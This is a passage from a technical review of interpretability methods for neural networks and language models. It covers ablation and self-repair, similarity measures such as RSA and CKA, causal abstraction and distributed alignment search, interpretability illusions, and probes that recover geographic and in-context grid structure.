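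For a small model that checks whether brackets balance, two partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84% of performance, and the most detailed one recovered 72%. On this scale, 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. A few months later, one of the researchers wrote that they were confused about how to interpret such percentages. A score of 72% could mean that the explanation omits many small details or that it is wrong about something important.

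### From information in one activation to a relation between two

Harding approaches the problem from philosophy, and asks when a network counts as using the information in its activations. The answer relies on probes as stand-ins for the ways later layers might read a property. An "ablate" intervention has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. If H measures a probe's uncertainty, g is the probe and h is the activation, the first requirement is

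H(g(edited h)) > H(g(h)).

A probe that assigns a 90% probability to a word being a noun rather than a verb has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit when the two are equally likely. If ablating this part-of-speech information makes the network's output worse, the network uses it.

A "correct" intervention instead moves the probes' predictions towards the truth. Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activation so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun makes the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

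Both interventions edit one activation at a time, and the probes read one at a time. Extending them to relations would require probes that read pairs of activations and interventions that edit pairs. The requirement to leave other properties unaffected would also have to change. If both objects are clearly red, they clearly match, so an intervention cannot make the match uncertain without making at least one colour uncertain. Re-pairing does not satisfy the ablate requirement, because a probe for the match would classify the new pair as confidently as the old one.

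The correct intervention is easier to adapt. Suppose both objects are red, but the network gives the second one the activation for blue, (3, −1), and answers "different". Changing the second activation to (3, 1) corrects its colour and makes the activations match. Changing the first activation to (3, −1) instead also makes them match, but leaves both colours wrong. If the network's answer depends only on whether the activations match, either change should produce the correct answer, "same". If it depends on the colours in some other way, changing the first activation may not help.

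### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a comparison that the network uses. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer's effect on the output increased, partly compensating for the loss. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported "backup heads" in GPT-2 small.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual heads in several families of models. They compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct contribution to that score:

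self-repair = change in score − change in direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An experimenter who looked only at the change in score would miss more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and that the score sometimes rose above its original value.

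Part of the repair doesn't involve any backup component. Before a transformer produces its output, it rescales the final activation by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the activation smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. If the total score is 10, the head's direct contribution falls by 0.5 and the remainder grows by a factor of 1.02, the change in the score is

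0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for about 30% of self-repair. They examined one head in the small model Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct contribution was largest. Rescaling amplified the remaining scores on 91% of these tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation.

If two attention heads compare the same activations, removing one may have little effect because the other still makes the comparison. Changing the activations before they reach either head avoids part of this problem, because both heads then receive the altered relation. Repeating the test with later components frozen at their original outputs would show how much those components normally compensate.

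### General damage

The opposite error is to mistake general damage for the loss of a particular computation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five language models. For each task, they identified and ablated a "circuit", the set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most.

For most tasks, ablating the task's own circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type, which would normally count as a successful control. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage. The average difference in accuracy loss was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of individual feed-forward neurons were more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task. These conclusions also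 held with mean ablation.

Huang found a similar problem with heads that seemed important for matching. Huang gave GPT-2 small four words followed by the first three again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them multiplied the correct word's probability by about 0.66 on average, compared with 0.97 for a random head and 0.95 for a random head from the same layers.

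This was strong evidence that the heads mattered, but not that they were specific to copying. Huang compared their effects on copying with their effects on simple arithmetic. The extra effect on copying was only weakly distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence for a difference was weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the selected heads passed the specificity test.

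Huang measured the probability of the correct answer because accuracy would have hidden much of the ablation's effect. GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on copying, so its confidence could fall a long way before its answers changed, and it scored 0% on arithmetic, so its accuracy could not fall at all. For a relation, the most useful control task would require the same two activations but no comparison between them, such as naming each colour separately.

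### Choosing a replacement value

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average across inputs. Any constant removes all the component's information about the current input, so the extra damage from a worse constant must come from spoofing. They tested the method on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Much of the damage in ordinary ablation studies may therefore come from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

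The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less in some cases. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Zero-ablating five random heads reduced it by about 6%. *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, found that mean ablation often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads.

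None of these comparisons concerns a relation between two activations. Optimal ablation would reduce spoofing in the colour example, but it would still delete one object's colour along with the match between the colours.

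## Similarity scores and flexible mappings that fit without showing use

Researchers often report a single score for how well a network's activations fit something else, such as a map, a set of human judgments or an algorithm. Some scores come from comparing distances without changing the network. Others come from interventions that use a mapping the researcher has trained to make them succeed. Either kind of score can be close to perfect even if later layers never use the structure it measures.

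### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tabulates the distances between a network's activations for different items, then compares this table with one for the same items from another source, such as people's similarity ratings, brain recordings or a second network. The score is the correlation between the two tables. A score of 1 means the entries rise together along a straight line, and −1 means one set falls along a straight line as the other rises.

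The distances between the three activations for Paris, London and Rome have a correlation of 0.92 with the distances between the cities, although three pairs would be far too few for a real analysis.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations for the same inputs. The researcher subtracts the average activation from each set, then tabulates the dot product of every pair of activations within the set. If K and L are the two tables, and ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, then

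CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ × ⟨L, L⟩).

The result lies between 0 and 1. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains that reordering the units, rotating all the activations together or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the result.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), they showed that CKA reliably identifies corresponding layers in networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, where several other measures failed. This is a good reason to use CKA to find similar layers, but it doesn't show what later layers do with the similarities.

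A high similarity score can also come from the choice of items. Suppose every red object in a set is round and every blue object is square. A network that encodes only colour and a network that encodes only shape could then have identical tables of distances. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) cites Dujmović and colleagues (2023), among others, on how correlations between stimuli confound such comparisons. Adding red squares and blue circles would distinguish the two networks, but it would not show whether either network compares its activations.

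### The same outputs from different distances

Even with well-chosen items, the distances between activations can change completely while the network's behaviour stays the same. Braun and colleagues study networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear step:

h = W₁x, y = W₂h.

Here x is the input, h the hidden activation and y the output. Let A be an invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes its effect. If we replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, every hidden activation changes from h to Ah, but the output is still

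W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x.

For example, let A multiply the first coordinate by 10 and leave the second unchanged. The original output weights are (1, 1), so the network adds the two coordinates. The new output weights have to be (0.1, 1) to undo A.

| City | Original activation | Original output | New activation | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (3, 4) | 7 | (30, 4) | 7 |
| London | (6, 8) | 14 | (60, 8) | 14 |
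| Rome | (4, −3) | 1 | (40, −3) | 1 |

Paris and London were the closest pair, at 5 units apart, and are now the furthest, at 30.3. Paris and Rome are now 12.2 units apart, and London and Rome 22.8. The correlation between these distances and distances on the ground falls from 0.92 to −0.60. CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.46, although the two networks compute exactly the same function.

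Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden activations but different outputs. If we keep the original activations but change the output weights to (1, −1), the outputs become −1, −2 and 7, yet any comparison of the hidden layers would give a perfect score.

These examples compare networks with different output weights, so they do not show that changing the activations in a fixed network would leave its output the same. If we applied A to the hidden activations and left the output weights at (1, 1), the output for Paris would change from 7 to 34.

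The examples also do not show that distances are irrelevant to a network that calculates them. Suppose later layers measure the distance between two activations a and b. To give the same results after the change, they would have to calculate

|A⁻¹(a − b)|,

which here means dividing the difference in the first coordinate by 10 before measuring the distance. The network still compares a with b, but a researcher who relied on ordinary distances would make the wrong predictions. As with attention heads, the relation that matters depends on the weights that read the activations. A low similarity score is therefore no evidence that a network makes no comparison, just as a high one is no evidence that it does.

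### Orderly geometry without any comparison

Braun and colleagues work out every combination of weights that solves a given task as well as possible in their two-layer networks. One task links items to their places in a hierarchy. Some of the perfect solutions allow almost any arrangement of hidden activations, and in one, the items' activations form the shape of an elephant.

Other solutions have to satisfy an extra condition, such as keeping the hidden activations and the output weights as small as possible overall. The training data then completely determine how similar the items' activations are, and items close together in the hierarchy have similar activations. This pattern reflects the task, but the network processes one item at a time, so the similarities between items have no effect on any output.

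Braun and colleagues also let networks drift randomly among solutions that gave the same outputs on the training data. RSA scores involving the more flexible solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Scores between the more constrained solutions stayed constant, but they were imperfect when one network kept its hidden activations and output weights small and the other kept all its weights small.

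Real networks often have activations that reflect the structure of their task, and noise in the weights may explain why. In these linear networks, resistance to weight noise favours such activations, while accuracy on new data and resistance to input noise do not. For example, in a network with one hidden unit, weights of 1 and 1 compute the same function as weights of 10 and 0.1. If we add random noise with variance 0.01 to each weight, an input of 1 gives an expected squared error of about 0.02 with the first pair and about 1 with the second, because the weight of 10 greatly amplifies the noise in the weight of 0.1.

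Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for such robust solutions could explain why different systems develop similar activations. They describe this preference as a bias of some learning processes, not a general rule. It would explain why a correspondence exists, but would not show whether later processing compares the activations.

Non-linear networks have some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

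They also made changes that preserve the network's outputs exactly for every input. One change was to add hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero. These units can add almost any pattern to the distances between activations, and RSA would count them along with the other units. But they cannot affect anything later in the network, and intervening on them would show this because no output would change.

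### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interventions can also test a whole algorithm at once. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful description of a network. The researcher chooses an alignment, which assigns a part of the network to each variable in the algorithm and translates the activations there into values of the variable. If τ is the translation, the requirement is

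τ(network's result after intervention i) = algorithm's result after intervention τ(i).

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same result as first translating the change and then making it in the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, measure this with interchange interventions. Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

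The choice of alignment can determine the result. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that answers "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and its second adds the two coordinates and answers "true" if the total is above 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce the activations (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28).

If the first hidden unit carried the first input, copying its value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) would change the answer to "true". But the copy makes the activation (0.60, 0.94), which totals 1.54, and the answer stays "false". If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1) again. Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating this forward gives (0.60, 1.28), which leads to "true". The network does fit the algorithm, but its variables lie along directions that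 don't line up with individual units.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and trains such a rotation so that interchange interventions produce, as often as possible, the answers that the algorithm predicts.

### Are two pairs alike?

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and has to decide whether the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. The correct answer for (A, A, B, B) is "true" because both pairs are equal. It is also "true" for (A, B, C, D), where both are unequal, and "false" for (A, B, C, C). An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

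e₁ = whether w equals x
e₂ = whether y equals z
answer = whether e₁ equals e₂.

To test it, a researcher could take e₁ from a run on (A, B, C, D), where it is false, and insert it into a run on (A, A, B, B). The answer should change to "false".

The network had three layers and solved the task perfectly on objects that were not in its training data. Geiger and colleagues compared this algorithm with two alternatives. One computes only e₁ before the final step, and the other stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives the best accuracies from three runs for a network with 16 units per layer and the largest subspaces they tried for it. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

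| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First equality relation only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

A search through groups of individual units reached an accuracy of only 0.60 for both equality relations in the first layer. Geiger and colleagues measured DAS's accuracies on the same data they used to train the rotation, so these accuracies alone do not show that the rotation works on new inputs.

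The variable e₁ is an activation that represents the result of comparing w with x, so the perfect score is evidence only that later processing uses that result. To test sensitivity to the relation between w and x, a researcher would have to intervene earlier, on the two objects separately and together.

Even a perfect score does not always show whether the network has made the comparison yet. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed by one word, as in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The first implies the second because every taxi is a car. DAS found a part of the activation in the ninth layer that matched the relation between the two words with an accuracy of 1.00.

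Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation to divide this part further. It split into one piece for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The part that had seemed to store a relation therefore stored the two words. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the original test could not distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words. In the equality network, by contrast, they could not recover the identity of the first object from e₁, scoring 0.51, so that network does seem to have stored the result of a comparison.

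### When the mapping supplies the answer

DAS allows only rotations and similar changes of direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They prove that a suitable mapping always exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
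- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Suppose a network judges whether two colours match. One of its layers produces (1, 0) for red–red, (−1, 0) for red–blue, (−2, 0) for blue–red and (2, 0) for blue–blue. The rest of the network answers "same" if the first number is positive. The network has therefore already compared the colours by this layer, and the rest of the network uses only the result.

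A researcher nevertheless claims that the layer carries the first colour and that the network later compares it with the second. The mapping can label each of the four activations with its first colour and keep everything else in a separate coordinate. Copying only the first colour from one run to another then creates four mixed cases that no ordinary input produces. The mapping can assign each mixed case to any unused activation with the right sign.

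| Input | First colour changed to | Answer the algorithm predicts | Activation assigned by the mapping | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | blue | different | (−3, 0) | different |
| red, blue | blue | same | (3, 0) | same |
| blue, red | red | same | (4, 0) | same |
| blue, blue | red | different | (−4, 0) | different |

Every intervention succeeds, so the claim gets a perfect score, but the researcher put the comparison into the table. The proof by Sutter and colleagues relies on the same freedom. The mixed cases are countable, while uncountably many activations lead to each answer, so the mapping can always assign a case to an unused activation that leads to the required answer. A similar problem arose with the relation V†, which fitted a look-up table only because it was defined by that table's answers.

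Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice. They repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, replacing the rotation with a neural network that can bend activation space but still has an exact inverse. With rotations, accuracy on new data fell sharply in the third layer, much as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the flexible mappings, it was almost perfect in all three layers, both for the two equality relations together and for the first relation alone.

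A more flexible mapping removed the difference between layers that had seemed to show where the network carried out each step of the task. In the best of five runs, the most complex mapping reached more than 80% for both equality relations in the first layer, even in a network with random, untrained weights.

In Sutter and colleagues' other main experiment, language models from the Pythia family read sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. They aligned the algorithm with the middle layer of models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

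| Model | Can it do the task? | Result with a flexible mapping |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes, random weights | no | perfect alignment |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, fully trained | no | alignment possible, but less accurate |
| 410 million parameters, throughout training | only from about step 3,000 | close to perfect with the eight-layer mapping |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these results go beyond what it guarantees. The random networks could not have supplied a solution, so the mapping must have learned part of the task itself.

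Flexible mappings did not always succeed. Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed around 50%, even in trained networks. Further experiments suggested that the mapping was too small for this algorithm, because the activations did seem to contain the object's identity. Training may fail to find a mapping even when a theorem proves that one exists.

### A direction that matters only when someone changes it

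Restricting the mapping to rotations does not remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that even copying a value along a single direction can be misleading. If v is a direction of length 1, copying along it from prompt A to prompt B changes B's activation to

new activation = b + ((a · v) − (b · v))v,

where a and b are the original activations for the two prompts.

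Suppose prompts A and B produce the activations a = (2, 0) and b = (−2, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. Later layers switch to A's answer if the second coordinate is above 1, but it is 0 for both prompts, so another part of the network normally determines the answer.

| What the researcher copies from A to B | New activation for B | Does the answer change? |
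|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | (2, 0) | no |
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | no |
| Second coordinate | (−2, 0) | no |
| Value along the diagonal (1, 1) | (0, 2) | yes |

The diagonal combines what Makelov and colleagues call a "disconnected" direction, which distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, with a "dormant" direction, which has an effect but does not distinguish the prompts. Copying along the diagonal turns the difference in the disconnected coordinate into a change in the dormant one. Methods that search for effective directions, such as DAS, will tend to find the diagonal.

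Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction in a language model that was identifying which of two people receives something. The direction lay inside a feed-forward block and seemed to carry the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this block contributed very little to the task. They also found the effect in factual recall, which could explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing weights that do not store it.

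They expect such directions to be common, because the hidden layer of a feed-forward block has many disconnected directions, which its output weights ignore. When one component passes a feature to another, any block between them is therefore likely to contain a misleading direction for that feature.

Copying along the other diagonal, (1, −1), would change B's activation to (0, −2), which pushes the second coordinate by the same amount in the opposite direction. One could therefore also describe both diagonals as carrying the difference between the prompts, with effects that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they consider it implausible that so many blocks would contain pairs of real variables that cancel perfectly.

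Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, they argued that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating the interventions and are not a fundamental flaw, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Geiger also co-authored the 2024 version of Makelov's paper, so the two sides overlap.

Whether the diagonal in the example is a cause depends on the definition. It is a cause if a cause is anything that changes the output when someone changes it. But differences along the diagonal don't explain why the network normally answers differently to A and B, because copying the whole activation has no effect. In a test of causal sensitivity, an intervention along the diagonal would show only that later layers can respond to it. A claim that the network uses a relation when it does a task also needs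 evidence about ordinary activations, for the same reason as in the cancelling example from Grant and colleagues.

Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace interventions altogether. In the same language model, they used DAS to find a direction for the same position information, and this one did seem to play the expected role. It lay in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, where they argue the illusion is less likely. They confirmed its role with experiments on the model's components as well as by the change in the final answer.

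### Making a good fit harder to get

One response to these problems is to limit the mapping, for example to rotations, which cannot store an arbitrary table of answers. In the Pythia experiments, accuracy with linear mappings followed the model's own progress on the task more closely than accuracy with flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues therefore lean towards linear mappings, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. The linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too may have learned part of the task.

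Too strict a limit on the mapping could miss real structure. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, such as numbers represented along a helix. A linear mapping can still isolate the subspace that contains a helix, even though the helix is curved. Restricting the mapping to be linear matters more when the goal is to separate variables that the network has mixed non-linearly.

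Researchers who train probes have faced the same choice, since a powerful probe can memorise answers that the network never calculated. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. Sutter and colleagues note that this earlier debate did not produce an agreed solution. A curve of accuracy against complexity is still more informative than a single score. In the 410-million-parameter model, simpler mappings became sufficient as training progressed, which the eight-layer mapping alone would not show.

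Another safeguard is to test the mapping on inputs it was not trained on. To test a relation, a researcher should hold back individual items and degrees of the relation from training, as well as particular pairs. The flexible mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that were all absent from training. In the colour example, the mapping would fail on green because green is not in its table.

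A random network provides a baseline. Geiger and colleagues tried rotations on untrained networks that performed at chance. Training the rotation did not raise accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. A researcher should therefore use the same mapping, layer width and amount of training for the random network as for the trained one. If both networks reach 100%, as with the Pythia models and flexible mappings, the score is not evidence of what the model learned in training. If only the trained network scores highly, its training has at least made the proposed variables easier to find.

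It also helps to test the method on a network whose algorithm is known. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network whose weights were set by hand to implement the algorithm for hierarchical equality. A mapping method should succeed on this network and fail on one built to solve the task in another way. However, neither baseline would reveal the dormant direction, which can occur in a trained network with a linear mapping. To detect it, the researcher should also copy the entire activation and check that the effect remains.

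These precautions also apply to the four-condition test. If someone trains a mapping to produce the pattern 1, 0, 0, 1, getting that pattern is weak evidence that the network compares two activations, because the mapping itself might perform the comparison. The test is more convincing when the replacements are obtained without such training. Feng and Steinhardt estimated their binding vectors by averaging differences between activations and did not adjust them to produce any particular answer. Lepori and colleagues, however, used training to find the parts of activations that carry shape and colour, so their success with new vectors on both objects is especially important.

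## Maps of places and grids inside language models

A probe can recover a recognisable map of the world from a language model's activations for place names. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through the Llama-2 models. They saved the activation at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the linear probes reached an R² of 0.91 on places outside their training data, and a more flexible probe reached 0.93. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the linear probes reached only 0.36.

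The probe could have supplied much of this geography itself. Suppose a model's activations say only which country a place is in, with one number per country:

France (1, 0, 0), Spain (0, 1, 0), Japan (0, 0, 1).

A linear probe for longitude with the weights (2, −4, 138) predicts that France is 2 degrees east, Spain 4 degrees west and Japan 138 degrees east, which are roughly their true longitudes. But in activation space each country is about 1.41 units from both of the others, so the distances there do not match distances on the ground.

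Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. For places in the missing country, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned coordinates, because its activations could also encode a hierarchy of regions that do not follow national borders.

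They also found individual neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions, and set some of them to zero in the smallest Llama-2 model. Zeroing one neuron worsened predictions most when the next word was part of a climate classification. Zeroing another often made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These neurons affect the model's predictions, but each could do so by responding to one place at a time.

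### Pushing a city towards its coordinates

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether changing the decoded location changes what a model does. They used two fairly small models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). In a similarity analysis of countries, activations matched geography only weakly. The average rank correlation was about 0.2, meaning that roughly 60% of comparisons between distances came out in the right order.

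For the interventions, they trained probes to predict coordinates and then changed a city's activation in small steps. The steps either moved the activation towards the city's correct coordinates by reducing the probe's error, or moved it away by increasing the error. In the first experiment, a separate classifier trained on the model's last layer predicted the city's country. Its accuracy rose when they moved the activations towards the correct coordinates, fell when they moved them away, and did not change when they added random noise.

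They also moved GPT-Neo's activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer.

The second experiment used GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and its administrative region and continued "is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues changed the layer 12 activation at the end of the city's name, using 80 steps in one direction or the other.

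| Measure | Towards the correct coordinates | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country is the top prediction | +0.18 percentage points | −49.6 percentage points |
| Correct country is in the top five | +0.35 percentage points | −69.8 percentage points |
| Average score for the correct country | +0.01 | −9.25 |

They suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates could not help much. But accuracy fell by 49.6 points to nearly zero, so it must have started at about 50%. If inaccurate coordinates had caused many of the model's mistakes, correcting them should have helped more.

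The changes in the two directions may also differ greatly in size. With a linear probe and squared error, the size of each step depends on the current error, so steps towards the target get smaller and steps away from it get larger. If each step changes the error by 10%, 80 steps towards the target leave almost no error, but 80 steps away make it about 2,000 times as large. An activation that has moved so far may disrupt later layers whether or not they use coordinates. Chen and colleagues did not report a comparison with random noise for next-word prediction, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage was specific to location.

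Even the orderly changes for Tokyo do not show that the model uses coordinates. In the example with three countries, suppose a researcher starts with Spain, (0, 1, 0), and uses the longitude probe to move it from 4 degrees west to 138 degrees east. The shortest such move gives about (0.01, 0.97, 1.03). Japan's number is now the largest, so a network that has no map and outputs the country with the largest number would change its answer from "Spain" to "Japan".

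A further difficulty for a claim about relations between activations is that moving Tokyo's activation, like any single intervention, changes both its position and its distances from other cities. Here the position is much more likely to explain the new answer, because the text names only one city and the model has no activation for Seoul or Buenos Aires to compare with Tokyo's.

The four-condition test would need a question about two cities, such as whether Paris is further north than Rome. Paris is at about 49 degrees north and Rome at about 42, so a model should answer yes. If the model compares latitudes, moving the activation for Paris 10 degrees south along the model's latitude direction should reverse the answer. Moving the activation for Rome 10 degrees south as well should restore it.

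### Real geography or the statistics of words

If a model does compare its activations for cities, the comparison might help because distances between the activations match distances on the ground, or because they match how people write about cities. This is the question of success relevance, and Williams proposes an experiment to answer it.

The experimenter would choose a layer and adjust the arrangement of its activations in two ways, first to bring it closer to the real-world structure and then, separately, to bring it closer to the pattern of which words occur together. If the model relies on the real-world structure, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second in at least one layer. The experiment needs cases where the two structures differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria"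 more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja".

The standard for better performance depends on how the model learned. Williams follows Shea in looking for the outcomes that shaped the system's present behaviour. During pretraining, a model predicts the next token in existing text, and training adjusts its weights according to how far the prediction was from the actual token. A model with no further training therefore succeeds when it predicts probable text, even if that text repeats a common falsehood.

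Many models then go through fine-tuning with human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training of the language model. If the reviewers prefer honest and helpful answers, the model learns to give certain answers partly because they are true. Williams concludes that such a model can have the task of answering truthfully, so the experimenter should count true answers instead of probable ones. Reviewers can also reward a falsehood they believe, so how far the argument applies to a particular fact depends on what they know.

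A model's task doesn't determine which structure it uses. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict text could still rely on real geography. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true capital and then change the answer. Or it might work directly from the statistics of country and city names.

By this standard, the experiment on GPT-Neo has two shortcomings. Both of its models were trained only to predict text, so Williams argues that Chen and colleagues should have scored them on probable answers instead of correct ones. Chen and colleagues also adjusted the activations only towards or away from real coordinates. Because they made no similar adjustment for word statistics, the results are not evidence for one structure over the other.

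Williams's experiment would need one more control to support a claim about relations, because any adjustment also moves the individual activations. The experimenter could rotate the whole arrangement, which would keep the distances between activations the same. A model that used only those distances would perform as well as before, while one that used each activation's own position would probably fail.

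### Learning a grid from a walk

Researchers can invent a map and teach it to a model in the prompt, which gives them control they lack over the geography it learns in training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to the squares of a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited on a random walk, in which every step goes to a neighbouring square. To continue the list correctly, the model has to name a neighbour of the last word.

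As the walk got longer, the model's activations for the words came to resemble the grid. "Apple" and "orange" might start close together because both are fruits, then move apart if the invented map put them far from each other. Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the last 50 words of the walk and measured the change with Dirichlet energy. This adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

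E = Σ Aᵢⱼ |hᵢ − hⱼ|².

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as the activations of neighbouring words move closer together. But it is also zero if every word has the same activation, in which case there is no map. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of these grids, therefore divides the energy by the total for all pairs.

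The same study adds a second measure, distance correlation, which is the correlation between the distance separating two words' activations and the number of steps between those words on the grid. It uses every pair of words, not only neighbours.

In a grid with "apple" and "bird" in the top row and "car" and "sand" below them, a faithful arrangement puts apple at (0, 0), bird at (1, 0), car at (0, 1) and sand at (1, 1). A scrambled arrangement swaps the activations for bird and sand. The table counts each pair once.

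| Arrangement | Energy | Energy divided by total | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 6 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Faithful | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scrambled, ten times smaller | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

The shrunken arrangement has by far the lowest energy, although it is still wrong. The change of size does not affect the other two measures.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at naming neighbours. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. The timing alone would be weak evidence that the predictions depend on the geometry, since a longer walk could improve both for separate reasons. In a preliminary intervention, however, changing the activations along the directions in which the grid was visible affected the model's ability to name neighbours.

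In another experiment, they placed the days of the week on a ring in a new order. With enough context, the model followed the new order, yet the two directions in which the activations varied most still showed the usual order of the week. The new ring appeared only in the next two directions. This is a reason not to read too much into the most visible pattern.

### Copying pairs of words

A model could continue the walk without an internal grid. It could use induction, answering "bird" after "apple" because "bird" has followed "apple" before, and this requires only a record of word pairs.

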